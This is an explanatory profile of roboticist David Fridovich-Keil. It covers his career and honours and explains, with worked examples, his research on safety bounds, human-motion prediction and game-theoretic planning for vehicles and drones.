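# David Fridovich-Keil: career and research in game-theoretic robotics

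## Who is David Fridovich-Keil, and what path did his career take?

David Fridovich-Keil is a roboticist and control theorist, and an assistant professor of aerospace engineering and engineering mechanics at the University of Texas at Austin. He studies how a robot or vehicle should act when the people and machines around it are also making decisions. His usual example is driving. A driver who wants to turn across traffic can't just predict what the oncoming car will do and plan around that, because what the oncoming driver does depends partly on the turn. Fridovich-Keil models such encounters as mathematical games and looks for ways to solve them fast enough for a moving vehicle. In an interview for the Oden Institute's *David Fridovich-Keil Receives O'Donnell Distinguished Research Award* (2026), he explained what makes this hard in practice: "I'm interacting with somebody, but I don't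 know exactly what they want."

### Two cars at a junction

Two cars approach an unmarked junction from different roads. The *state* is the list of numbers needed to work out what can happen next, here each car's position, heading and speed. The *control input* is what a driver can set from moment to moment, here steering and acceleration. A *cost* is a number that is low when things go as the driver wishes. It rises with lost time and harsh braking, and very steeply as the cars get close.

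Suppose first that the second car is parked. Only one person is then making decisions, so the task is one of *optimal control*. *GrAVITree* (Washington, Fridovich-Keil and Schwager, 2023) sets out a standard version. The state x advances by a known rule, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where u is the input. Each step adds a cost g(xₜ, uₜ), and the planner looks for the inputs that minimize the total. The inputs must stay within what the engine and brakes can deliver, and the car must stay on the road and end on the far side of the junction.

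If the second car also has a driver, the next state depends on both drivers' inputs, and each driver has their own cost. This is a *dynamic game*. Each driver's best plan depends on the other's, so "the best plan" no longer has an obvious meaning. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither driver can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone. If s₁* and s₂* are the two strategies and J₁ is the first driver's total cost, the condition is J₁(s₁*, s₂*) ≤ J₁(s₁, s₂*) for every strategy s₁ available to the first driver, and likewise for the second driver.

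A crude version of the junction, with invented costs, illustrates the condition. Each driver either goes or waits, and each cell lists the first driver's cost first.

| | Second driver goes | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver goes** | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **First driver waits** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the first driver goes and the second waits, neither has a reason to switch, because switching alone would raise the first driver's cost from 0 to 2 or the second's from 1 to 10. They also have no reason to switch if the second driver goes and the first waits. There are therefore two equilibria, and the table doesn't show which one the drivers will reach. Real driving is harder still, since drivers choose from a continuous range of speeds and steering angles many times a second.

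A driver could fix every action in advance, for example by deciding to accelerate for two seconds and then hold speed. Control theorists call this an open-loop strategy. A *feedback strategy* is a rule that gives an action for whatever state the cars are in, so the driver brakes if the other car fails to slow. The difference matters even when nothing unexpected happens, because edging forward into the junction makes much more sense against a driver who will respond by slowing down than against one whose actions are already fixed.

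Working out a full feedback strategy requires a lot of computation, so many robots use *receding-horizon planning* instead. The planner plans the next few seconds, the vehicle carries out the first part of that plan, and the planner starts again from the new state. Frequent replanning recovers much of the responsiveness of feedback, but it does not provide a rule for states the vehicle has not reached.

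### Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford

Fridovich-Keil earned a B.S.E. in electrical engineering from Princeton in 2015. He completed a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2020, supervised by the control theorist Claire Tomlin. According to Stanford MSL's page *David Fridovich-Keil*, he worked in Tomlin's Hybrid Systems Lab and belonged to the Berkeley AI Research lab. His doctoral work produced some of the first efficient methods for game-theoretic motion planning, a subject that began to interest him during a summer at the self-driving company Nuro.

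According to his CV, *Resume* (2026), he stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher from June to August 2020, then was a postdoc with Mac Schwager at Stanford from September 2020 to June 2021. Schwager runs Stanford's Multi-Robot Systems Lab.

At Stanford, he worked on "exploiting computational parallelism in stochastic optimal control problems", according to the Oden Institute's profile, *David Fridovich-Keil*. In a stochastic problem, the next state depends partly on chance. The road may be slippery, for example, or the other car may or may not stop. A planner then has to minimise the average cost over many possible futures, which is slow if a computer works through them one at a time. But many of the calculations don't depend on each other, so a machine with many processors can do them simultaneously. In April 2021 he gave a talk at Stanford on parallelizable methods for "multimodal"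 problems of this kind. "Multimodal" usually means that the possibilities fall into separate clusters, as when the other car either goes or waits.

*GrAVITree*, which he wrote with Schwager and Patrick Washington of Stanford, is closely related to that work, but its problem is deterministic. The algorithm builds a tree of states backward in time from the goal. In each round it picks a random state, finds the nearest point already in the tree, tries several random inputs backward from that point, and keeps the one that ends furthest from the existing tree. It then checks whether any older point would have a lower-cost route through the new one, and rewires the tree if so. The tree therefore stores a route to the goal, and its cost, for every point in it. Washington and colleagues prove that this cost never falls below the true optimum and never rises as the tree grows. They leave convergence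 to the optimum across the whole state space for later work.

Two features make the method useful for robots. It stores the discarded connections along with the tree, so when a new obstacle appears, the computer can rule out the blocked connections and find new routes without starting over. It also yields a feedback law by interpolating a control input for states that the tree does not contain. In the demonstration, a weak motor had to swing up and balance a pendulum, with a neural network replacing the equations of motion. The method stabilised the pendulum in settings where rival techniques failed. A pendulum has only two state variables, so this test was much simpler than controlling cars at a busy junction.

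Two of Fridovich-Keil's other papers with Schwager, both from after he left for Austin, are about traffic. *Self-Supervised Traffic Advisors* (Sun, Kousik and colleagues, 2022) proposes putting a fixed camera and a small computer at each intersection. The computer learns to predict the camera's next video frames, which needs no human labelling because each prediction can be checked against the real frames moments later. Each device also sends its neighbours a short list of numbers, so that the next camera can predict a car before it comes into view. In training, the receiving device sends back how its error would change if the message changed, and the sender uses this to adjust its network.

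They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 11,200 training frames from eight camera positions. Prediction quality fell only slightly as the network grew, from 0.966 with two cameras to 0.950 with eight, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. That is encouraging for scaling, at least up to eight cameras. The results show little about how much the messages help, since all three networks used them.

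In a follow-up study, *Connected Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning with Video Predictions from Smart, Self-Supervised Infrastructure*, Sun, Kousik and colleagues (2023) examined the same question with a simulated car. They replaced the predicted video with two times for each pixel, when something will next occupy that spot and when it will leave. If a five-metre car moving at 10 metres per second reaches a one-metre patch of road after 2.0 seconds, the patch is free again no earlier than 2.5 seconds. A path planner can check a proposed route directly against these times. The simulated car used receding-horizon planning, updating its plan 20 times a second. In a control condition without replanning, it never reached its goal.

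In 20 trials with four cameras, the car reached the goal 65 per cent of the time when a single network saw all the images, 60 per cent when separate devices exchanged messages, and 50 per cent when they did not. Sun and colleagues call the advantage of communication substantial, but the difference is 12 successes versus 10, which could easily be due to chance. The successful runs with communication involved about 15 collisions each. The car drove without its own sensors to isolate the contribution of the roadside cameras. In practice, the researchers would use such cameras in addition to a vehicle's sensors.

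Neither traffic paper uses game theory. Both forecast what the other drivers will do and then plan the car's motion around that forecast, an approach that fails when those drivers are reacting to the car.

### The laboratory in Austin

Fridovich-Keil joined UT Austin as an assistant professor in August 2021. The university's profile, *David Fridovich-Keil*, still listed him at that rank in late August 2026, and no promotion seems to have been announced since. He directs the Control and Learning for Autonomous Robotics Laboratory (CLeAR). He is also a core member of Texas Robotics, the university's robotics programme, and of the Oden Institute for Computational Engineering and Sciences, where he had been an affiliated member in early 2024.

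In UT Austin's *Welcome New Faculty Member David Fridovich-Keil* (2021), he described the field's appeal as a mix of the subtle and the practical, and offered a simple test for a self-driving system: "Would I want to sit in this car?" His group's membership list at the Oden Institute's Center for Autonomy includes a doctoral student who spent three years in the self-driving industry, at Uber's vehicle unit and then at Aurora, as well as others from aerospace, electrical engineering and computer science.

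He co-supervises several of them with colleagues, including Sandeep Chinchali, Amy Zhang and especially Ufuk Topcu, who works on autonomous systems in the same department. Topcu co-authored 19 of the 62 refereed papers that Fridovich-Keil's CV lists for the Austin years. Since August 2023, Fridovich-Keil has also advised AeroVect Technologies on motion planning, prediction and control for driverless airport vehicles.

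His graduate course, "Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Agent Systems", ran each autumn from 2021 to 2023, according to the CLeAR Lab. It grew into a short textbook for students early in graduate school, *Smooth Game Theory* (Fridovich-Keil, 2024), first printed in September 2024. The book covers "smooth" games, which have a continuum of actions and costs with usable derivatives, and most of his research relies on this formulation. The derivative shows which small change of action would lower a player's cost, so methods of numerical optimisation can be applied. The usual treatment of game theory concentrates instead on games with a finite list of actions, where the cost of one action need not reveal anything about the cost of the next, and in the worst case a computer has to try them all.

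The book also examines what each player knows when making a decision. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Fridovich-Keil proves that moving second is never worse than moving first, because the second player can respond to the first. In other games, moving first can be better. In one of his examples, two office mates decide whether to commute. If both stay at home, each has a cost of 2; if both come in, each has a cost of 1; anyone who comes in alone has a cost of 4. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. But if one of them commits first and the other can see that choice, the first will choose the office and the second will follow, so each has the lower cost of 1. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, with a leader and a follower. In the junction table above, a driver who could visibly commit first would go, and the other would wait.

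### Honours

In 2015, the US National Science Foundation awarded Fridovich-Keil a Graduate Research Fellowship, which supports promising students through a research degree. In 2019, he was a Pioneer at Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading conference that selects a group of early-career researchers as Pioneers each year. Berkeley gave him the Demetri Angelakos Memorial Achievement Award in 2020, which recognizes graduate students who go out of their way to help their colleagues.

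Fridovich-Keil won the National Science Foundation's CAREER award in 2024 for work on game-theoretic models of traffic. The award is among the most prestigious US grants for junior faculty. Riley and Harris (2024) explain in *David Fridovich-Keil Wins NSF CAREER to Develop Game Theory Models* that it provides up to five years of funding to people who combine strong research with teaching.

He received two more honours in 2026. One is a Starting Career Chair from Hi! PARIS, a centre for artificial intelligence and data analytics founded by Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC Paris. École nationale des ponts et chaussées' *Three projects from the Hi! PARIS International Visiting Chairs program* (2026) reports that the centre invited eleven professors from abroad that year, but it is unclear whether his chair belongs to that scheme. The other is the Peter O'Donnell, Jr.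 Distinguished Research Award, which the Oden Institute announced in April for his research across robotics, control theory and game theory. The award includes research money, which he said would let him support a broader range of students and projects.

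## What safety guarantees did he work on at Berkeley, and with whom?

Between 2017 and 2019, Fridovich-Keil worked on safety guarantees for robots that have to plan while they move. Some of them cover physical disturbances such as wind, and hold as long as the disturbance stays within a stated limit. Others cover people, and hold only with a certain probability. His main collaborators were his supervisor, Claire Tomlin, and two fellow Berkeley researchers, Sylvia Herbert and Jaime Fisac. Much of the work builds on FaSTrack, a method that Herbert, Mo Chen, Fisac, Tomlin and others published in 2017 without Fridovich-Keil.

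### FaSTrack

To plan quickly, a robot has to use a simplified model of how it moves. Its planner might treat a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, as a point that can change direction instantly. The real machine has to tilt before it can turn, and wind pushes it around, so it strays from the plan. Engineers usually allow for this by keeping plans some distance from obstacles, and choose that distance by judgement. Herbert, Chen and colleagues showed how to calculate the distance in *FaSTrack* (2017).

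They treat the problem as a zero-sum dynamic game. One player is the real vehicle, which tries to stay close to the planned point. The other controls both the planned point and the wind, and tries to move the point and the vehicle apart. This assumption covers the worst plan a planner could produce, although no real planner has that aim. Let r be the vehicle's state relative to the planned point, and ℓ(r) the distance between the two. The value of the game, V(r), is the largest distance that will ever occur, starting from r, if both players play optimally.

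Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for calculating V. The computer lays a grid over the possible relative states and starts with V(r) = ℓ(r), the present distance. It then works backward in short time steps, replacing V(r) with max{ℓ(r), W(r)}, where W(r) is the lowest V the vehicle can guarantee one step later against the worst plan and wind. When the values stop changing, the smallest one on the grid is the *tracking error bound*. A vehicle that starts on its plan never has to stray further than this. The same values yield a feedback strategy for staying inside the bound. The vehicle needs that strategy only near the edge and can use any other controller elsewhere, such as one that saves fuel.

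All this happens before the flight, because the game depends only on the relative state, not on where the obstacles are. In flight, the computer enlarges each obstacle it senses by the tracking error bound and passes them to an ordinary planner. The vehicle will avoid the real obstacles as long as the planned point stays outside the enlarged ones.

Herbert and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among stationary obstacles, with plans at up to 0.5 metres per second and wind of up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction. The bound was 0.81 metres in each direction, a large margin for a slow vehicle in light wind, so the planner could only use gaps more than 1.62 metres wide.

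The method's limitation is its grid, which multiplies in size with every extra state variable. With 121 values per variable, two variables need about 15,000 grid points and four need about 214 million. Herbert and colleagues could handle ten variables only because the quadrotor's motion splits into three smaller problems, one for each direction in space.

Fridovich-Keil's 2020 dissertation, *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, describes an alternative he developed with Vicenç Rubies-Royo, Herbert and Tomlin. Small neural networks learn which extreme setting of each control is best in each state, so the computer needs no grid. For a vehicle with four state variables, this cut the computing time from three days to 30 minutes. It also produced a controller for a seven-variable quadrotor model that was too large for a grid and could not be split into smaller parts. But the bound is only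 reliable if the engineers already know the worst possible disturbance. If a second network has to learn the disturbance, it may learn one that is too mild, which could make the bound too small. The team flew a quadrotor with a controller trained this way, and it stayed well inside the calculated bound, but they had no guarantee that it would.

### Planning at several speeds

The tracking error bound grows quickly with the speed of the plan. Suppose a vehicle moving in one dimension can change its velocity by at most 1 metre per second each second, and is keeping pace with a planned point at 0.5 metres per second. If the point suddenly reverses, the vehicle needs a second to match its new velocity, and in that time their relative position shifts by half a metre. A controller can at best split this shift evenly, which gives a bound of 0.25 metres either side. At twice the speed, the shift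 is 2 metres and the bound is 1 metre.

A robot with one planner therefore has to choose between flying fast and fitting through narrow gaps. Fridovich-Keil, Herbert and colleagues (2017), in *Planning, Fast and Slow*, offered a way to do both, which they presented at a robotics conference in 2018. The robot has several planners with different top speeds, each with its own tracking error bound. In flight, the computer builds a tree of waypoints as follows:

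1. It picks a random point and finds the nearest waypoint already in the tree.
2. It tries to connect the two with the fastest planner, enlarging the obstacles by that planner's bound. If the path is blocked, it tries the next fastest, and so on.
3. If the new leg is slower than the leg before it, the computer checks that the robot can get inside the smaller bound before the new leg begins. This may mean flying the earlier leg more slowly too. If that fails, the computer can drop the point or go further back up the tree.
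4. It keeps the quickest complete route to the goal and continues sampling until its time runs out. If the robot senses a new obstacle, the computer plans again.

The third step is the difficult one. Speeding up is safe for the quadrotor because the larger bound contains the smaller one, but slowing down can require extra room. A car circling a point as tightly as its steering allows, for example, can't get closer by turning harder, so it has to swing out of the circle first and then come back in. For such cases, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solve a second game, in which the vehicle must get inside the smaller bound despite the worst plan and wind. They record how far out it might go on the way and use this distance, the *safe switching bound*, as the margin around obstacles while the vehicle slows down.

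They tested the method on a Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadrotor, while cameras measured its position about 235 times a second. According to the dissertation, the quadrotor had three planners with top speeds of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 metres per second, and the team allowed for disturbances of up to 0.6 metres per second. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles and stayed well inside the bound, even as the bound changed size. In a simulation, a standard controller let the quadrotor leave its bound and hit an obstacle, while the controller from the game kept it inside. The calculations before the flight took just over four minutes, and planning in flight usually took well under a second.

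However, the flight did not test the hardest part of the theory. In this quadrotor model, the safe switching bound equals the larger tracking error bound, so slowing down needs no extra room. A vehicle that has to swing outward first, like the circling car, would have been a harder test.

### Exploring without getting trapped

The safety proof in *Planning, Fast and Slow* relies on the planned point always being able to stop or go back if a new obstacle blocks the way. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air and needs room to turn, so it could crash after entering a passage that looks open but is closed at the far end.

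In *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018), Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin proposed that such a vehicle enter a state only if it already knows a safe route from there to the goal or back to its starting point. The route must lie entirely in space the vehicle has seen to be clear, with a margin for the tracking error bound from FaSTrack.

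To apply the rule, the computer samples random states and keeps those the robot can safely reach from home. For each of these, it looks for a safe way back. If it finds one, it marks the state as returnable, along with all the states on the way there. The robot travels only through returnable states. On each trip, it goes to one it hasn't visited and then loops home, while its sensors reveal more free space. Because the obstacles don't move, a safe route stays safe.

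Fridovich-Keil and colleagues prove that a robot following this procedure can always return home or reach the goal. They also prove that it will eventually find the goal with probability 1 if it can do so without breaking the rule, though the proof sets no limit on how long this takes. The robot will never enter a one-way passage if it can't see the far end from outside, so it can't reach a goal when such a passage is the only route.

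They demonstrated the method in one simple simulated environment, where the goal lay straight ahead but a narrow dead end was hidden just beyond sensor range. The simulated quadrotor followed plans with a constant speed and a limited turning circle. It began with tight loops near home and eventually took a longer route to the goal. Its sensor detected every obstacle within range perfectly. The proof also depends on this assumption, which real sensors do not meet.

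### Predicting people with model confidence

A planner can't sensibly prepare for the worst a person might do, as it can for wind. Fridovich-Keil points out in his dissertation that it is virtually impossible to avoid another road user who wants to collide with you. A robot that planned for this would often find no route at all. Robots therefore have to settle for making collisions unlikely, which requires predicting what people will do.

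He co-authored work on this problem with Anca Dragan, whose InterACT Lab at Berkeley studied how robots and people interact, and with Andrea Bajcsy, Fisac, Herbert, Tomlin and Steven Wang. Dragan and Ellis Ratner also co-authored the paper on ILQ Games, his 2019 algorithm for dynamic games.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a standard model of someone who usually, but not always, takes the best action. Let Q(x, u) measure how good action u is for a person in state x. In their example, the person is walking to a known goal, and Q is minus the total distance they will have to walk if they begin with u. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ):

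P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions u′. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. If β is very large, the person almost certainly takes the shortest route.

Researchers traditionally call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as *model confidence*, a measure of how much the robot should trust its model. If someone walks around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, the person is behaving sensibly and the error is in the robot's model.

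The computer starts with several possible values of β and updates their probabilities each time the person moves. By Bayes' rule, each value's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed action given that value.

To illustrate one update with invented numbers, suppose a person is 3 metres from the goal and can step 1 metre straight towards it or away from it. A step towards the goal makes the total walk 3 metres, so Q = −3. A step away makes it 5 metres, so Q = −5. The computer uses only two possible values, β = 0 and β = 1, and initially assigns them equal probability. The person then steps away from the goal.

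| | β = 0 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a step towards the goal | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Probability of a step away | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Belief in this β before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the person steps away | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it, rescaled to add up to 1. For β = 1, this gives (0.12 × 0.50) / (0.12 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.19. The predicted probability that the next step will also be away from the goal rises from 31 to 43 per cent. If the engineers had fixed β at 10, that probability would be about two in a billion, however many steps away from the goal the person had already taken.

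The 2018 system used about ten values of β. It gave older observations less weight, so that confidence could recover once the person became predictable again. It predicted positions further ahead by applying the action probabilities one time step at a time. A high β produces a narrow band of likely positions leading to the goal, and a low β spreads them over a wide area.

The planner then uses FaSTrack's tracking error bound to check each possible flight path. For each moment of the path, it takes every position the quadcopter could occupy within that bound, adds a margin around the person, and works out the probability that the person will be close enough for a collision. It rejects the path if this probability exceeds 1 per cent at any moment. With a threshold of zero, the quadcopter would have to avoid every place the person could physically reach, whatever the value of β.

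To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed the recordings while a simulated quadcopter flew past. They compared the adaptive method with two fixed values of β, one low (0.05) and one high (10). When people walked straight to a goal the quadcopter knew about, all three versions performed similarly. When people had to go around a spill it didn't know about, the adaptive version generally kept further from them and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal it didn't know about, the adaptive version kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster.

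In the spill setting, even the low-confidence version, whose wide predictions should have made it cautious, came closer to people than the adaptive one. Fisac and colleagues do not explain why. The people in the recordings had no quadcopter to react to, though the team separately flew a real one, a Crazyflie, around a person.

In Fridovich-Keil's dissertation, fixing β at 20 produced confident but wrong predictions, and the quadcopter collided with a pedestrian. With an adaptive β, it avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly. The chapter draws on the 2019 journal version of the work, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues. The chapter also uses the method to predict the motion of a simulated car that swerves around a pothole or turns onto a road missing from the robot's map. In both cases, the predictions widened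 once the car left the expected route.

The 1 per cent threshold applies to each moment of a flight, so the risk over the whole flight can be higher. The planner would accept a path with ten moments that each carry a 0.9 per cent chance of collision, but if those risks were independent, the total would be nearly 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate tends to understate the risk. They argue that the risks overlap heavily, since someone who is clear of the robot now will probably still be clear a fraction of a second later, and that the robot can replan as a danger develops. Both points are reasonable, but they don't make 1 per cent a guaranteed limit for the whole flight. The probabilities also depend on how accurate the model of the person is, even with β adjusted.

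On her project page, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, Herbert lists a 2019 sequel, co-written by Fridovich-Keil, that extends the method to several robots and people. She also suggests making predictions in continuous space instead of on a grid. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) used specialised hardware to speed up the method's Bayesian updating.

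The 2018 and 2019 papers also assume that people do not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues defend this as a cautious choice for a small indoor drone, which should keep out of people's way, and say it only helps if someone does step aside. The assumption is much less suitable for a car in traffic.

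## How did he come to treat driving as a game?

As a graduate student, Fridovich-Keil interned at Nuro, where he worked on predicting what other drivers would do and planning the vehicle's response. He later told the Oden Institute about an office joke that anyone who could predict what Nuro's own vehicle would do next wouldn't need a planner. When drivers react to each other, a perfect forecast of the whole scene would indeed already contain the vehicle's own plan. "I realized we need to be solving games to do this," he said.

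Soon afterwards, he talked for at least two hours with Andy Packard, a Berkeley control theorist and one of his mentors. He said the conversation "set me on the technical direction I've been on ever since". He didn't say what they discussed, but in their 2019 paper on ILQ Games, he and his co-authors thanked Packard for his insights on linear-quadratic games.

### Why predicting first can fail

Most autonomous systems predict what others will do and then plan around that prediction, as Fridovich-Keil's own work on confidence-aware prediction did. In his dissertation, he considers this reasonable for a pedestrian who is looking at a phone, but a dramatic simplification at junctions and merges, where drivers watch each other.

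*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can go wrong. If a car trusts a forecast that a pedestrian will get out of the way, it may drive dangerously. If it ignores how other people will react, it can't find plans that rely on their reactions.

An invented example puts numbers on the problem. Two cars are about to merge, at speeds a and b in metres per second. Each driver would like to travel at 10, but the merge goes smoothly only if the two speeds add up to 16. Their costs are:

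first driver: (a − 10)² + (a + b − 16)²

second driver: (b − 10)² + (a + b − 16)²

Suppose each driver predicts that the other will travel at 10. Each then minimises (a − 10)² + (a − 6)², which gives a = 8, so both predictions are wrong. Each driver has a cost of 4 and, seeing the other at 8, would rather have chosen 9.

At the Nash equilibrium, the derivative of each driver's cost is zero. This gives 2a + b = 26 and a + 2b = 26, so a = b = 26/3, or about 8.67. Each driver's cost is then about 3.56.

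The drivers could also approach 26/3 by repeatedly correcting their forecasts. If each now predicts 8, both choose 9. They then predict 9 and choose 8.5, predict 8.5 and choose 8.75, and so on. Researchers call this iterative best response, and some have used it for drone racing and lane changes. It can be slow because every driver needs a complete new plan in each round.

### ILQ Games

The merging example is easy because the costs are quadratic. Their derivatives are linear, so finding the equilibrium only takes two linear equations. Something similar holds over many time steps if the dynamics are linear too, which makes the problem a linear-quadratic game. Real traffic is neither linear nor quadratic, so ILQ Games solves a series of linear-quadratic games that approximate it. It extends a standard method for a single decision-maker, the iterative linear-quadratic regulator. The algorithm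 works as follows:

1. **Simulate.** The computer starts with a feedback strategy for each player, which can be as crude as leaving the controls alone. It works out the path x̂(t) that results and the inputs ûᵢ(t) along it.
2. **Linearise the dynamics.** It replaces the equations of motion with linear ones that are accurate near that path. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that turns by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves sideways at 0.998 metres per second, and the linear version gives 1. At 1 radian, the true figure is 8.4 and the linear version gives 10.
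3. **Approximate the costs.** It replaces each player's cost with a quadratic one that has the same value and slope along the path, and nearly the same curvature.
4. **Solve the linear-quadratic game.** Working back from the last time step, it finds a Nash equilibrium of the approximate game. Each player's strategy has the form uᵢ = ûᵢ − Pᵢ(x − x̂) − αᵢ. The matrix Pᵢ sets the response if the state drifts off the path, and αᵢ changes the path itself.
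5. **Take a small step.** It multiplies αᵢ by a step size η, for example 0.01. With η = 1, the players would adopt the whole solution, and might end up so far from the old path that the approximations no longer held. With η = 0, they would repeat the old path.
6. **Repeat.** It simulates the new strategies and goes through the steps again until the path stops changing.

Solving the linear-quadratic game for N players and n state variables takes on the order of N³n³ operations per time step. A grid like FaSTrack's grows far faster. With 14 state variables and 121 values for each, it would need about 10²⁹ points. ILQ Games avoids such a grid by searching only near the current path, so it can miss a better solution elsewhere.

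### From a simulated junction to a taxiway

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues first simulated a junction with two cars and a pedestrian. Each car had five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and front-wheel angle) and the pedestrian had four, making 14 in all. The algorithm planned five seconds ahead and, without a helpful starting guess, found a solution in under 0.25 seconds on a 2017 laptop. In the solution, one car pulled ahead of the other, then slowed and swerved to give the pedestrian room.

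They then tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which had to cross a room while two people walked through it. Cameras tracked all three. The robot solved a new game every quarter of a second, looking ten seconds ahead and starting from its previous solution, and each game took under 50 milliseconds. In the run they describe, one person made a sharp right turn that the robot had not expected, and it changed its path to keep its distance. The robot assumed that both people also wanted to avoid a collision, so it could plan less cautiously than a robot that assumed it had to do all the avoiding itself.

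The largest test took place at a small commercial airport. According to the dissertation, the same software sent new game solutions to the actuators of a Boeing test aircraft ten times a second, with a supposed intruder on the taxiway. Fridovich-Keil promised details later and did not report how well the aircraft performed, so the test mainly shows that the software could run at that speed on a full-size vehicle.

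The best evidence on reliability comes from a simulation in which three people had to swap places in a narrow hallway while staying a metre apart. The researchers ran the algorithm from 500 random starting strategies and replaced the six runs that failed to converge. Nearly all the others settled into one of three sensible patterns, which differed in who made way for whom. But five converged to solutions where people came within half a metre of each other. The game penalised closeness but did not forbid it, so a run could converge and still produce an unsafe solution.

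### A change of coordinates

The linear approximation in step 2 is one reason the algorithm needs small steps. For many vehicles, there is a way around it. Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019), in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*, used an established technique called feedback linearisation. The effect of steering depends on a car's speed v and heading θ, so position responds to it nonlinearly. But if the planner chooses the car's acceleration along two fixed directions, z₁ and z₂, position responds linearly at every speed and heading. A formula then converts these choices into a turn rate and a forward acceleration:

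turn rate = (z₂ cos θ − z₁ sin θ) / v

forward acceleration = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

The linear equations are now exact, so the computer can skip step 2 and take larger steps. But the first formula divides by v, so it fails for a stationary car, which can't accelerate sideways. The new coordinates also distort the costs, turning a simple preference for a certain speed into an expression with a square root and a kink at zero speed. This made the algorithm unstable in two of the three test scenarios, a roundabout and a high-speed overtaking manoeuvre. In those two, the researchers replaced the speed preference with a penalty for straying from a point that moves along the lane at the desired speed.

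They ran both versions with 324 combinations of settings per scenario. The new one converged more reliably in all three, but it was not always faster. The dissertation gives these average times for successful runs, with standard deviations:

| Scenario | Original ILQ Games (seconds) | Feedback-linearised version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.87 ± 0.96 | 0.40 ± 0.31 |
| Roundabout | 0.42 ± 0.53 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
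| Overtaking | 0.44 ± 0.41 | 0.51 ± 0.32 |

The difference in overtaking is small compared with the spread. The steadier times may matter more to a vehicle that has to replan on schedule, since an occasional long delay can be worse than a slightly higher average.

### What the algorithm finds

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge two theoretical gaps, one of which is that they can't guarantee ILQ Games will converge. With one decision-maker, a computer can check that each step improves the plan and shorten the step if it doesn't. In a game, a step that helps one player may hurt another, so there is no single measure of improvement to check.

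The other gap is that the strategies the algorithm converges to may not be even a local Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning one where no player can gain by a small change of strategy. They are a Nash equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation.

*The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) explains why an exact answer is hard to compute. A player choosing an action should allow for how everyone will react later, so the computer needs the slope of each later strategy, or how much the strategy's action changes when the state changes. That slope depends on the second derivatives of the strategies that follow, which depend on the third derivatives of the strategies after those. In a game with 100 time steps, the calculation for the first step would involve hundredth-order derivatives.

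Laine and colleagues keep the slopes of later strategies but ignore their higher derivatives. They call the result a *quasi-Nash equilibrium*. It matches a true equilibrium if the costs are convex and the dynamics and constraints are linear. Otherwise, errors build up as the computer works backward from the end of the game, and the researchers expect the two solutions to differ considerably. They believe a closer approximation would be impractical to compute. Their algorithm can also fail to converge, and the paper clarifies these two problems without solving them.

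The algorithm's main practical advance is that it handles hard constraints. Engineers can require a minimum distance between cars, whereas the hallway game could only penalise closeness. In the example, a car changes lanes on a freeway with two others nearby, and its cost function includes a "politeness" term that counts one neighbour's cost as partly its own. The algorithm solved this in four rounds. In the first two, the part that decides which constraints matter got stuck in a loop, so the algorithm accepted an imperfect step and continued.

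### Choosing whom to play against

All these examples have three players, and a busy street has many more. If each new player adds its own state variables, n grows along with N, so under the N³n³ formula, doubling the number of players can multiply the work by up to 64. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, measured slower growth with a different solver. Its time rose with the cube of the number of players, or about eightfold for each doubling, which is still too steep for a crowd.

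Their solution is to leave most people out of the game. A neural network takes everyone's movements over the past second and gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1. The robot then solves a game with only the neighbours who score above 0.5, and repeats the process as it moves. During training, the scores weight each neighbour's contribution to the robot's cost. The training favours low costs, few neighbours and scores close to 0 or 1. Unlike ILQ Games, the method computes open-loop strategies and relies on replanning to respond to surprises.

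In simulations with ten players, the robot's game included an average of 2.75 players, counting the robot itself. If solving time grows with the cube of the number of players, this would cut it by a factor of nearly 50, though Qiu and colleagues don't report the time saved. The smaller game was also somewhat less safe, as the robot's closest approach to anyone averaged 0.50 metres, compared with 0.57 metres when it considered all ten players.

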